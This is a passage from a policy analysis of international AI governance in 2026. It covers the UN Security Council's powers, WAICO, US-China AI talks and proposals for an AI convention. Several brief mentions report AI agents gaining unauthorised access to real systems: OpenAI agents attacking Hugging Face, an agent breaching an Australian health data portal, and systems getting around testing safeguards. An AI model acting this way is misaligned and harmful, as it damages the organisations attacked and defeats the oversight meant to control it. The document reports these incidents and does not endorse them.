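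Time is a bigger problem for AI. The panel cites research in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that trend held during a four-year treaty negotiation, those tasks would be more than 100 times longer by the end, even at the slower rate. An agreement on methods, such as a common format for incident reports, could come much sooner, and regulators in Brussels or Brasília could then write it into laws that bind companies. Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the Dialogue's work on safety, seems similarly confident that governments need not start from nothing. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) describes the roadmap as "already in our hands".

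Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that the UN may strengthen the companies it wants to restrain. The capacity fund could do this if it spent most of its money on American chips and cloud services. Teaching local evaluators to test foreign models would be less likely to strengthen those companies, because the evaluators' skills would remain useful whichever company a government bought from.

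Giving every state a seat has so far affected what governments discuss more than how companies behave. Developing countries have used their seats to put money, languages and access to computing on the same agenda as catastrophic risk. At the Assembly's high-level week, 135 leaders raised AI in 2026, compared with three in 2017. The Bridgetown framework, due in November 2027, will show whether that attention can produce an agreed method for testing models. Guterres leaves office in December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

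### The five questions

1. **Who is bound?** Nobody, as far as AI is concerned. The Assembly's decisions bind members only on the UN's internal affairs, such as its budget.
2. **Does the rule reach frontier developers?** No. The panel can study them, but only through information that others already have or that companies volunteer.
3. **What happens on a breach?** Nothing beyond criticism from other governments.
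4. **How long did it take?** The panel's first report came 21 months after the Global Digital Compact. No legal duty has followed.
5. **What can non-OECD states decide?** They can outvote the OECD's members on any resolution, and China and Chad have one vote each. They can create panels and start treaty talks, but they cannot make the leading AI states take part.

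## The UN Security Council: power to bind every state, subject to five vetoes

The UN Security Council can order every UN member to change its laws, a power the General Assembly lacks. It has used this power against terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The Council first met on the risks of AI in 2023 and has discussed the subject since, but it has never required states to do anything about frontier models.

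### How fifteen governments can bind 193

The Council's power to bind states comes from Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the treaty every state accepts when it joins the UN. The Council must first find, under Article 39, that something threatens or has broken the peace. It can then order measures short of military force under Article 41, which gives cutting trade, communications and diplomatic relations as examples but does not limit the Council to them. In 1993 the Council set up a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia under Chapter VII, and the tribunal's judges later held that Article 41 allowed it.

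Under Article 25, a Council decision binds all members without ratification, even those that had no seat when the Council took it. Members may need new domestic laws to comply, and under Article 103 the decision prevails over conflicting obligations in their other treaties. States must carry out what the Council "decides" under Chapter VII but can decline what it "urges".

The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two years. A decision needs nine votes in favour and fails if any permanent member votes against it. Abstaining does not count as a veto.

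Even if all five permanent members support a resolution, it needs the votes of four elected members. Seven of the ten elected members can therefore block it by abstaining or voting no, and African, Asian and Latin American states hold seven of the elected seats. All seven would have to withhold their support, though, while a permanent member can block a resolution alone. In 2026, eight of the fifteen members were outside the OECD: China, Russia, Bahrain, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia.

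### Resolution 1540: a law for every state in seven months

In September 2003 US President George W. Bush asked the Council to make all states outlaw the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The permanent members spent the winter negotiating a draft among themselves and showed it to the elected members in March 2004. By then it was public that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had run a network selling nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The main weapons treaties mostly covered what governments did, which left an obvious gap for private sellers. The Council adopted resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004, and its duties applied to all states at once.

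The resolution requires every state to have laws that forbid private groups and individuals to make, acquire, transport or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to help others do so. States must also guard the related materials, police their borders and control exports, including goods that only pass through their ports. The resolution's phrase "appropriate effective" laws leaves each government some freedom over how to write them.

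A committee of the Council's fifteen members follows up on the resolution with help from a small group of experts. States report to it on their laws, and it helps those that need legal or technical assistance find a donor. First reports were due after six months. After two years, 62 of the UN's then 191 members had not filed one, though nearly all have since. The reports mainly describe laws and procedures, and the committee has no power to inspect laboratories or ports. The Council has not punished any state solely for failing to carry out the resolution.

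Many developing countries objected before the vote. India argued that the Council was acting as a world legislature, a role the Charter did not give it. Pakistan, then an elected member, doubted that fifteen states could properly make law for all the others, especially when the five permanent members had nuclear weapons and the draft did not require them to disarm. Indonesia wanted a negotiated treaty. Some governments feared that a Chapter VII resolution could later be used as an excuse for military action, and poorer ones worried about the cost of new border and export controls.

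The sponsors made some concessions. They added the offer of assistance, confirmed that the resolution would not change anyone's rights under existing weapons treaties, and gave the committee a term of only two years. China got them to remove a reference to intercepting shipments. Pakistan then voted in favour. But the Council has kept renewing the committee, most recently until 2032.

### What an AI resolution could require

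The Council could use the same model for AI, telling every state what its domestic law must achieve and leaving governments to regulate the companies. The strength of the legal case would depend a good deal on which duty the Council imposed.

| Possible duty on every state | Closest precedent | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Outlaw private use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction | Resolution 1540, which already covers most of this | Strong |
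| Make companies protect models with dangerous weapons or hacking abilities from theft | The duty in resolution 1540 to guard dangerous materials | Fairly strong, if tests have shown the abilities |
| Report serious AI incidents that affect other countries | No close precedent | Arguable, and easier to defend after a major attack |
| Test or license every model above a compute threshold | None | Weak |

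The Article 39 finding of a threat to the peace would be the weakest point. The Council has wide discretion over what counts as such a threat, and in 2014 it applied the term to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. But most models above a compute threshold are commercial products with lawful uses, and the compute used to train one is poor evidence that it endangers peace. In 2004 the Council could also rely on treaties in which most states had already renounced chemical and biological weapons. Governments have no comparable agreement on which AI models are too dangerous to release.

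Resolutions on broad, long-term risks are also politically harder to pass in the Council. In December 2021 Niger and Ireland proposed a resolution on climate change and security that would have imposed no emission limits. Twelve members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it, arguing that the Council was the wrong place for the issue.

If an AI resolution passed, its committee could adjust the technical details without a new treaty. Such committees work by consensus, so an elected member like Liberia could block a change to a threshold for as long as it held its seat. Verification would be harder, because either the United States or China could veto inspections of its own data centres. The Council has created inspectorates before, notably for Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, but it imposed that one on a defeated country.

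### The meeting of September 2026

The Council has mostly held discussions about AI. At the first, in 2023, China warned that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that the Council had followed other UN bodies on AI rather than leading them.

On 23 September 2026 France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired a Security Council meeting. The four outside speakers were Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. Amodei and Delangue were due to speak by video link, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026).

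Amodei made the most detailed requests. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better evaluation and verification, and an international system for reporting serious safety incidents. The agreements on biological weapons would be close to what resolution 1540 already requires. Altman argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and called on rival countries to cooperate. Bengio told the members that the dangers were "real and imminent" and that no member could contain the threat alone.

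The United States rejected a global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wanted governments to build their own expertise and use international cooperation to share good practice. "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand," he told the Council, according to IPS Journal. He has a point, since most governments cannot test a frontier model. But it is a weaker argument against international rules on incident reports, which would help governments understand the technology. At the General Assembly the day before, President Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

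China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. His proposals sound closer to Amodei's list than the American position does, but governments could carry them all out without a binding Council decision. Britain and France argued for more public control, and Barrot called for an international framework.

Seven elected members came from Africa, Asia and Latin America: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Somalia, Bahrain, Pakistan, Colombia and Panama. They received little press coverage. The Hürriyet Daily News account covers the positions of four permanent members and none of these seven. According to IPS Journal, many Council members insisted that it should not encroach on the work of other UN agencies. Countries that rarely sit on the Council have good reason to want this, because they have a vote in the General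 Assembly.

Writing in IPS Journal, the former OECD chief of staff also criticised the guest list. Apart from the governments, Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry. France had invited no women, no civil society groups and nobody from the Global South. Inviting the scientific panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa of the Philippines, would have partly fixed this. Another criticism was that the meeting left out AI's effects on jobs and inequality. The Council would struggle to regulate those under its peace and security mandate, but that mandate did not restrict the choice of speakers.

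### Why Washington and Beijing have to agree first

The permanent members gave up little by adopting resolution 1540 in 2004, because it did not restrict their own arsenals. A duty to test frontier models would fall mainly on American and Chinese firms, and either government could veto it. The two governments would probably agree more easily on rules against terrorists and criminals, or on limits for models that other countries want to build, than on limits for themselves. Developing countries could then see the draft only after the bargaining was over, as they did in 2004.

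Disagreement between the United States and China can also delay a resolution that almost everyone supports. In 2020 the Council took more than three months to back a ceasefire during the COVID-19 pandemic, largely because the two countries disagreed about mentioning the World Health Organization.

On AI, American scepticism about the UN is the more immediate obstacle. Tony Oweke told Stokel-Walker that a larger UN role would require convincing the US government, "an extremely uphill task". The opinion article in The Indian Express similarly argues that, in two decades of UN talks on cyberspace, states agreed on norms only when the main adversaries took part. It says any wider arrangement must be built on, at minimum, direct contact between the United States and China.

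### The incident channel and the dialogue

Talks between the United States and China on AI began poorly. In 2024 American officials went to Switzerland to discuss AI risks, but the Chinese side dismissed fears of runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally saw American proposals to limit a technology as a trap. Later that year the two countries nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

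The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under President Trump in September 2026, as part of a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, though Chinese accounts still refer to an AI dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

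The incident channel is for urgent warnings, while the separate dialogue covers risks and benefits in general. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start or defined which incidents would justify using it. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said the channel was still being set up. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

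If an AI agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the US government could not warn the Chinese government unless the company reported the incident first. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, therefore told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. They would also have to agree on a threshold for passing a report on, find technical staff and protect sensitive information. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm.

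A channel between Washington and Beijing does little for other states. Australia later discovered that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals, and the American and Chinese plans would not have required either country to warn Australia.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States had tightened its chip controls. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included it. Neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone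 would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement concerns armed forces, so it puts no duty on companies that sell models to the public.

Trump's position on regulation remains unclear. He said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he promised to oppose any "globalist" regulation, while Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). Trump's statements are compatible if he meant national rules and bilateral understandings, but that would still rule out a Council resolution.

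It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave 27 November as the confirmed date (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*), but neither government had announced a result by late November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in Caixin that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

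Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. If he is right, a binding resolution is a long way off. A serious accident could change that quickly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council took 17 days to order every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism.

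### The White House accord

The American alternative to international control is a voluntary agreement with companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised to monitor their models internally, have a team verify that monitoring, bring in outside auditors and give their boards independent oversight. Trump called the promises "morally binding". The Indian Express article concluded that self-regulation had become American doctrine.

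The accord directly covers several companies that a Council resolution could reach only through American law. It also includes Google and Meta, which did not sign the Paris Call six weeks later. An outside auditor with good access might learn more about a model than a UN committee reading government reports. But the accord has no legal force, and it leaves out Chinese developers. Other governments, whose hospitals and banks also depend on these models, have no part in it and no right to see the auditors' findings.

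### The five questions

1. **Who is bound?** Nobody yet, where frontier models are concerned. A Chapter VII decision would bind all 193 members, and companies through their laws.
2. **Does the rule reach frontier developers?** It could, but the United States and China can each veto it. The White House accord reaches American developers that choose to take part.
3. **What happens on a breach?** The Council can impose sanctions, except on a permanent member that vetoes them. Under resolution 1540 it has relied on reports and offers of help.
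4. **How long did it take?** Seven months from proposal to legal duty for resolution 1540. On AI, three years of meetings have produced no duty.
5. **What can non-OECD states decide?** China and Russia can veto anything. Elected members can block a text if seven of them hold out. Chad, which last had a seat in 2014–15, can only ask to speak, but it would have to obey.

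## The World AI Cooperation Organization: a China-led treaty body of mostly non-OECD states

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental organisation that China proposed in 2025 and will host in Shanghai. China has one vote, like every other member, and lacks the veto it holds in the UN Security Council. By August 2026, 38 states had signed the founding treaty. All 37 whose names are public are outside the OECD.

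### From a speech to a treaty in under a year

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The plans were initially ambitious. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described a body that would set global AI standards. In November 2025, President Xi Jinping told Asia-Pacific leaders that it could develop international rules for governing AI, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

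No government other than China's had formally announced that it would join before the signing on 16 July 2026, according to a Reuters report in HuffPost Greece. Representatives of 29 states signed that day, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Kazakhstan's government took public comments on its plan to sign until 15 July, the day before the ceremony, Mail.ru reported.

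Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July. By 12 August, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, was referring to 38 founding states. The WAICO agreement mainly sets up an organisation, which is much easier to agree on than rules for how governments use AI, such as those in the Council of Europe's AI convention, which took five years to get from its first committee to a signing ceremony.

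### Who signed and who stayed out

The most complete list comes from SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, the work of a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. It has 37 names. Sorted by UN regional group, they look like this:

| UN regional group | Member states | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
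| Africa | 54 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 193 | 29 | 8 | 37 |

The African signatories include Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa. The Asian signatories include Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Vietnam and four Central Asian states. The four Eastern European signatories are Belarus, Georgia, Russia and Serbia, and the five from Latin America and the Caribbean are Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua and Venezuela. Brazil and Indonesia have both opened talks on joining the OECD, so the signatories may not all remain outside it.

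WAICO has brought in states that were in none of the older initiatives. Only six African and ten Asia-Pacific states belonged to any of the seven initiatives that the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence counted in 2024, so at least seven of WAICO's African signatories and five of its Asian ones must have been in none of them. SESEC also reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 states have nearly half of the world's land and people. By ordinary population figures, they have about 40% of the world's people, and more than two-fifths of those live in China.

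Some large developing countries have not signed. Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on BRICS (a group of large emerging economies), counts seven of the group's 11 members among the signatories: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not signed. Sytnik points out that the declaration BRICS leaders adopted in Delhi on 12 September welcomed the Shanghai conference but did not mention WAICO, which 29 states had founded on the eve of the conference. India has its own claim to speak for the Global South and little reason to strengthen China's, but Sytnik thinks it might join if WAICO gave its members real influence over decisions. She thinks the question could come up in 2027, when China chairs BRICS.

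Bangladesh has chosen to be an observer, and Singapore was still considering an invitation. Of the signatories, only China has developers at the frontier.

### What the agreement provides

An article-by-article commentary by Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), a legal scholar at the University of the Aegean in Greece, lists four purposes in Article 2 of the agreement: making human-centred AI available to all, creating a fair and non-discriminatory environment for developing it, widening access to the technology, and dealing jointly with its risks. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI. But a frontier model that finds software flaws can be equally useful to a hospital's security team and a military hacking unit, so WAICO will have to decide whether it may discuss such a model.

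Article 3 also gives WAICO six functions. It is to match countries that need AI with members that can supply it, help members build capacity, encourage scientific cooperation and open-source software, cooperate with other international organisations, and support the UN's work on AI governance. The function closest to regulation is to "align and coordinate" AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

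Every member has a seat on the Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council elects its chair with "due regard to equitable geographical distribution" and can create working groups and admit observers. Any state may apply for membership. Article 10 names no criteria, but the Council must approve each application. Joining is still much easier than at the Council of Europe, where a single existing party can block an applicant.

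Members pay annual contributions under Article 9, using the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. The union has ten classes, plus a special one for the least developed countries, so Mozambique would pay far less than China. WAICO can also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve each outside contribution, and none may distort the organisation's purposes.

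Members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes.

### How a vote would work

Under Article 7, the Council needs two-thirds of all members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If it cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision.

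If all 38 signatories joined, the quorum would be 26. If only those 26 voted, 18 votes would carry a decision, fewer than half of the membership. If all 38 voted, a decision would need 26 votes, and 13 members could block it. The 13 African signatories would then have just enough votes to stop a proposal if they voted together. China would need 12 other members to vote with it to do the same.

The fallback to a vote denies a single small state the veto it would have under a pure consensus rule, as in the OECD's Inclusive Framework on tax. But it also prevents a large member from holding up the whole organisation, as Russia has been able to do in the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls. The fallback's effect will depend largely on how long the chair lets members seek consensus before calling a vote, and the Council has not yet written its rules of procedure.

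The treaty takes effect with three ratifications. Magliveras warns that two members would then form a quorum and one vote could carry a decision. One vote would be enough only if the other member abstained, because a one-to-one split falls short of the required two-thirds. A Council of three states could still settle the budget, the staff rules and the first work programme before most signatories had a vote, which gives governments that care about these choices a reason to ratify early.

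### Whether the Council can bind its members

The Council could bind members on AI standards only if they had agreed to this in the founding treaty, as UN members agreed in the Charter to be bound by the Security Council's decisions. Neither Magliveras nor Sytnik mentions a comparable clause in the WAICO agreement. The words "align and coordinate" suggest that governments will try to make their own rules compatible without handing rule-making to the Council.

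Magliveras is more open to binding rules. He suggests that WAICO might produce "legally binding principles and guidelines" without another treaty, and that the UN would then find it hard to ignore them, but he cites no article that would allow this. Article 6 makes the Council the decision-making body, but this does not establish that a Council decision on AI standards binds members that voted against it.

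According to the published commentary, the Council can make decisions that bind all members on the organisation's own affairs, such as contributions and admissions, but it can only coordinate and recommend on AI standards. Members that wanted a binding rule, for example on testing frontier models, could negotiate a separate treaty within WAICO, and each would choose whether to ratify it.

A recommendation can still determine what people buy and use. According to Sytnik, China has for years promoted its standards by proposing new technical committees, signing mutual recognition agreements, and writing its national requirements into contracts and aid programmes. If a Chinese company built an AI system for Zambia's hospitals and the contract required a WAICO test format, Zambian officials would have to use it even though their parliament had never voted on it.

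WAICO has one advantage over the G7's Hiroshima code because China is a member, while no Chinese developer appears on the code's register. If China wrote a WAICO testing standard into its own law, the standard would bind some of the world's strongest developers. But China can already regulate them without WAICO, and the other members could not force it to adopt the standard. American developers would still be outside WAICO's reach.

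### Is the treaty in force?

China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, the business news site Yicai reported, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China had taken the lead in ratifying and would keep working to get the organisation running. It was evidently not yet operating.

Russian Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin then signed a decree accepting the agreement and told the foreign ministry to notify China, Vesti reported on 18 November. Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification. China receives the notice because it is the treaty's depositary, the government that keeps the original and records who has joined. The role is clerical, and a depositary must carry it out impartially.

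The Russian business site Klerk then reported that the agreement would enter into force on 26 November 2026. If so, a third state must have consented by then. This is possible, because governments sometimes ratify without much publicity and many of the signatories get little coverage abroad.

The same article gives 26 November as the date Russia's decree took effect, and the decree is the more likely explanation. Many Russian government decrees take effect once seven days have passed after the day of publication, so one published on 18 November would take effect on 26 November. By late November no third state had publicly consented, and China, which as host and depositary had good reason to publicize the treaty's entry into force, had not announced it. The treaty was therefore probably still one ratification short. Any of the 36 remaining signatories could provide it, so the treaty should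 enter into force much sooner than the Council of Europe's convention, which still needs four more ratifications.

### An equal vote and China's offers

Supporters of WAICO present it as the organisation that poorer countries had asked for. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi called it a response to the Global South in his speech the day after the signing, and that Guterres told the same audience that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology. A Chinese research institute, cited in PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, contrasts WAICO's openness with American export controls and exclusive groups. Any state may apply without first changing its export laws or promising to avoid a rival bloc.

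InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reported that Xi also announced 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for developing countries, and cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. China plans to set up centres for applying AI with such regional groups and to give 30 countries its MAZU system, which warns of dangerous weather. Spread evenly over the 134 countries of the G77, the training offer comes to about 37 places each, which would be a large gain for a ministry with two AI specialists. Weather warnings save lives in countries that cyclones hit regularly, such as Mozambique, but they have nothing to do with frontier safety.

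These are promises by the Chinese government, and WAICO's members have no vote on how it keeps them. Sytnik's case for a new body alongside the UN is the best one: the UN can agree on principles but does not hand out chips, cloud capacity or rights to models. WAICO is supposed to bring buyers and suppliers together, but neither commentary mentions any obligation on members to supply anything, and China itself is short of the most advanced chips. At the Shanghai conference, Huawei showed a system that links many of its own chips to train large models. A member that bought one would have to weigh the American warning that using Huawei's AI chips may break US export rules.

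Sytnik is also one of the sharper critics, although her own country has signed. She argues that equal votes in the Council do not give members an equal part in preparing its decisions. Under the agreement, the Secretariat and the chair should be regionally balanced, but rotation is not compulsory. The agreement does not cap how much one donor may give, and it has no public register of donations or procedure for conflicts of interest. A Chinese company could therefore, with the Council's approval, pay for much of the work on a standard for products it hoped to sell.

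She also notes that WAICO has no permanent, independent body of technical experts. If the Secretariat proposed a test for dangerous hacking ability, Lesotho could vote on it, but its delegates would have to trust the Secretariat's engineers or seek outside advice. The UN's scientific panel could offer a second opinion on the general evidence, though not on a particular draft. Many members would probably rely on experts from China, which has by far the most.

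SESEC raises the same doubt about standards and compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. It does not say whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese-led standards. The Council could reduce the risk without changing the treaty by adopting a rotating chair, publishing donations, and setting up a working group of experts from several regions. Whether the first members take these steps will be better evidence of China's intentions than the voting rule.

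### Brazil's position

Brazil signed the WAICO agreement while its Congress was working on an AI law that resembles the EU's. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. It would ban some uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and require impact assessments for high-risk systems. People affected by a high-risk system could ask for an explanation and a human review. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 2% of its Brazilian turnover, capped at 50 million reais per violation.

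Political alignment explains the EU's absence from WAICO better than its mandatory AI rules do. Magliveras expects governments with such rules, above all the EU, never to take an interest in WAICO, but Brazil's signature suggests that a domestic law is not the real obstacle. The Council apparently cannot override national law, so Brazil could keep its bans and fines even if WAICO recommended looser rules. Russia has also had its own AI law since 1 September 2026, and China has regulated AI services for years.

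Brazil also adheres to the OECD's AI Principles and belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, so WAICO gives it another forum without its losing one. It gains a vote on any standards that Chinese suppliers may later bring to Latin America, and some bargaining power with the United States, which in November began requiring licences for Brazil's purchases of advanced chips. The burden of membership is modest for now, consisting of an annual contribution and a few officials' time. It would grow if the Council began to adopt standards that conflicted with Brazilian law, or if the United States made chip licences depend on staying out of WAICO.

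### The five questions

1. **Who is bound?** Probably nobody yet. Once the treaty is in force, members will owe contributions and must respect the Council's decisions on the organisation's own affairs. Its AI standards appear to be recommendations.
2. **Does the rule reach frontier developers?** There is no rule so far. A future standard could reach Chinese developers if China put it into law, but not American ones.
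3. **What happens on a breach?** The members concerned consult each other. No court or arbitrator can decide the case.
4. **How long did it take?** Ten days less than a year from proposal to signature. Sixteen months after the proposal, two states had consented and no duty concerning AI applied.
5. **What can non-OECD states decide?** Everything the Council decides, with one vote each. Thirteen of 38 members could block a proposal at full attendance. China has more influence than its vote suggests, and Chad, which is not among the 37 named signatories, could apply to join.

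## Proposals for a UN convention and an international AI agency

A UN convention on AI would be a treaty open to every state, and an international agency could check whether its parties complied. Neither exists. In September 2026, leaders from 20 states asked UN members to explore such an institution, and five days later Singapore raised the idea of a convention. Neither proposal came with a draft text, but researchers have written some, and older treaties show which designs have worked.

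### What the Finnish-Norwegian call asks for

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. The text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, points to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It makes three requests:

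1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, which include mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses "capability thresholds".

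The word "binding" does not appear in the call, but some coverage used it. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) described the text as a call for binding oversight, and cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* wrote of binding standards. The call uses "mandatory" only for the tests that companies should put in their own protocols. A company can usually change its own protocol, so a lasting duty to test would need a national law or a treaty. Hindustan Times noted that the call does not create an agency or specify the thresholds.

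An institution that convenes states when a model crosses a capability threshold must be able to tell when that happens. Unlike training compute, a model's capabilities become known only through testing, so an institution with no right to test models or see test results would have to wait for a developer or a government to come forward. Støre compared his proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspectors, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The call's own wording is weaker, because an institution could "enable" verification merely by publishing a test method.

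The call had 22 signatures at its launch, 21 from 20 states (Finland's president and prime minister both signed) and one from the president of the European Commission. Thirteen of the states belong to the OECD. The other seven are Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates are in Asia, so The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* was wrong to call Singapore the only Asian signatory. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

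The statement remains open to other leaders. Reports in the following days disagreed about whether France had joined, and ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) said that it had not. If France did join, the signatories are 14 OECD states and seven others. ChannelNews suspected that some absent governments did not object to the content but preferred to lead their own initiative. That seems right, since Britain wanted to work through its G20 presidency and France launched the Paris Call seven weeks later. The six states that signed the Paris Call on its first day were France and five that had already signed the Finnish-Norwegian statement.

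### Singapore's idea of a framework convention

On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should explore all options, including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He was concerned about people losing control of autonomous systems, criminals or terrorists using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and widespread political and economic disruption. He called for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye also asked the Assembly for a common legal framework, Garekar reported.

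A framework convention on AI could begin with a duty to report serious incidents, a small secretariat and a yearly meeting of the parties. Later protocols could add compute limits or testing rules. This would probably be much easier to negotiate than a complete treaty, but governments could join the convention and then never agree on a protocol.

A convention negotiated at the UN would give non-OECD states more say from the start than the Council of Europe's did, because the 133 non-OECD UN members that cannot yet join that treaty could help write this one. The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, as it did on tax. Balakrishnan said that a durable system must give every state a stake, whether or not it has advanced models or much money. The size of that stake depends on the institution. Of his two examples, the ITU gives states equal votes, while the IAEA reserves board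 seats for states with advanced technology.

Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask developers to stop, because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake. Most researchers who have drafted treaties disagree with him on this.

### What researchers have drafted

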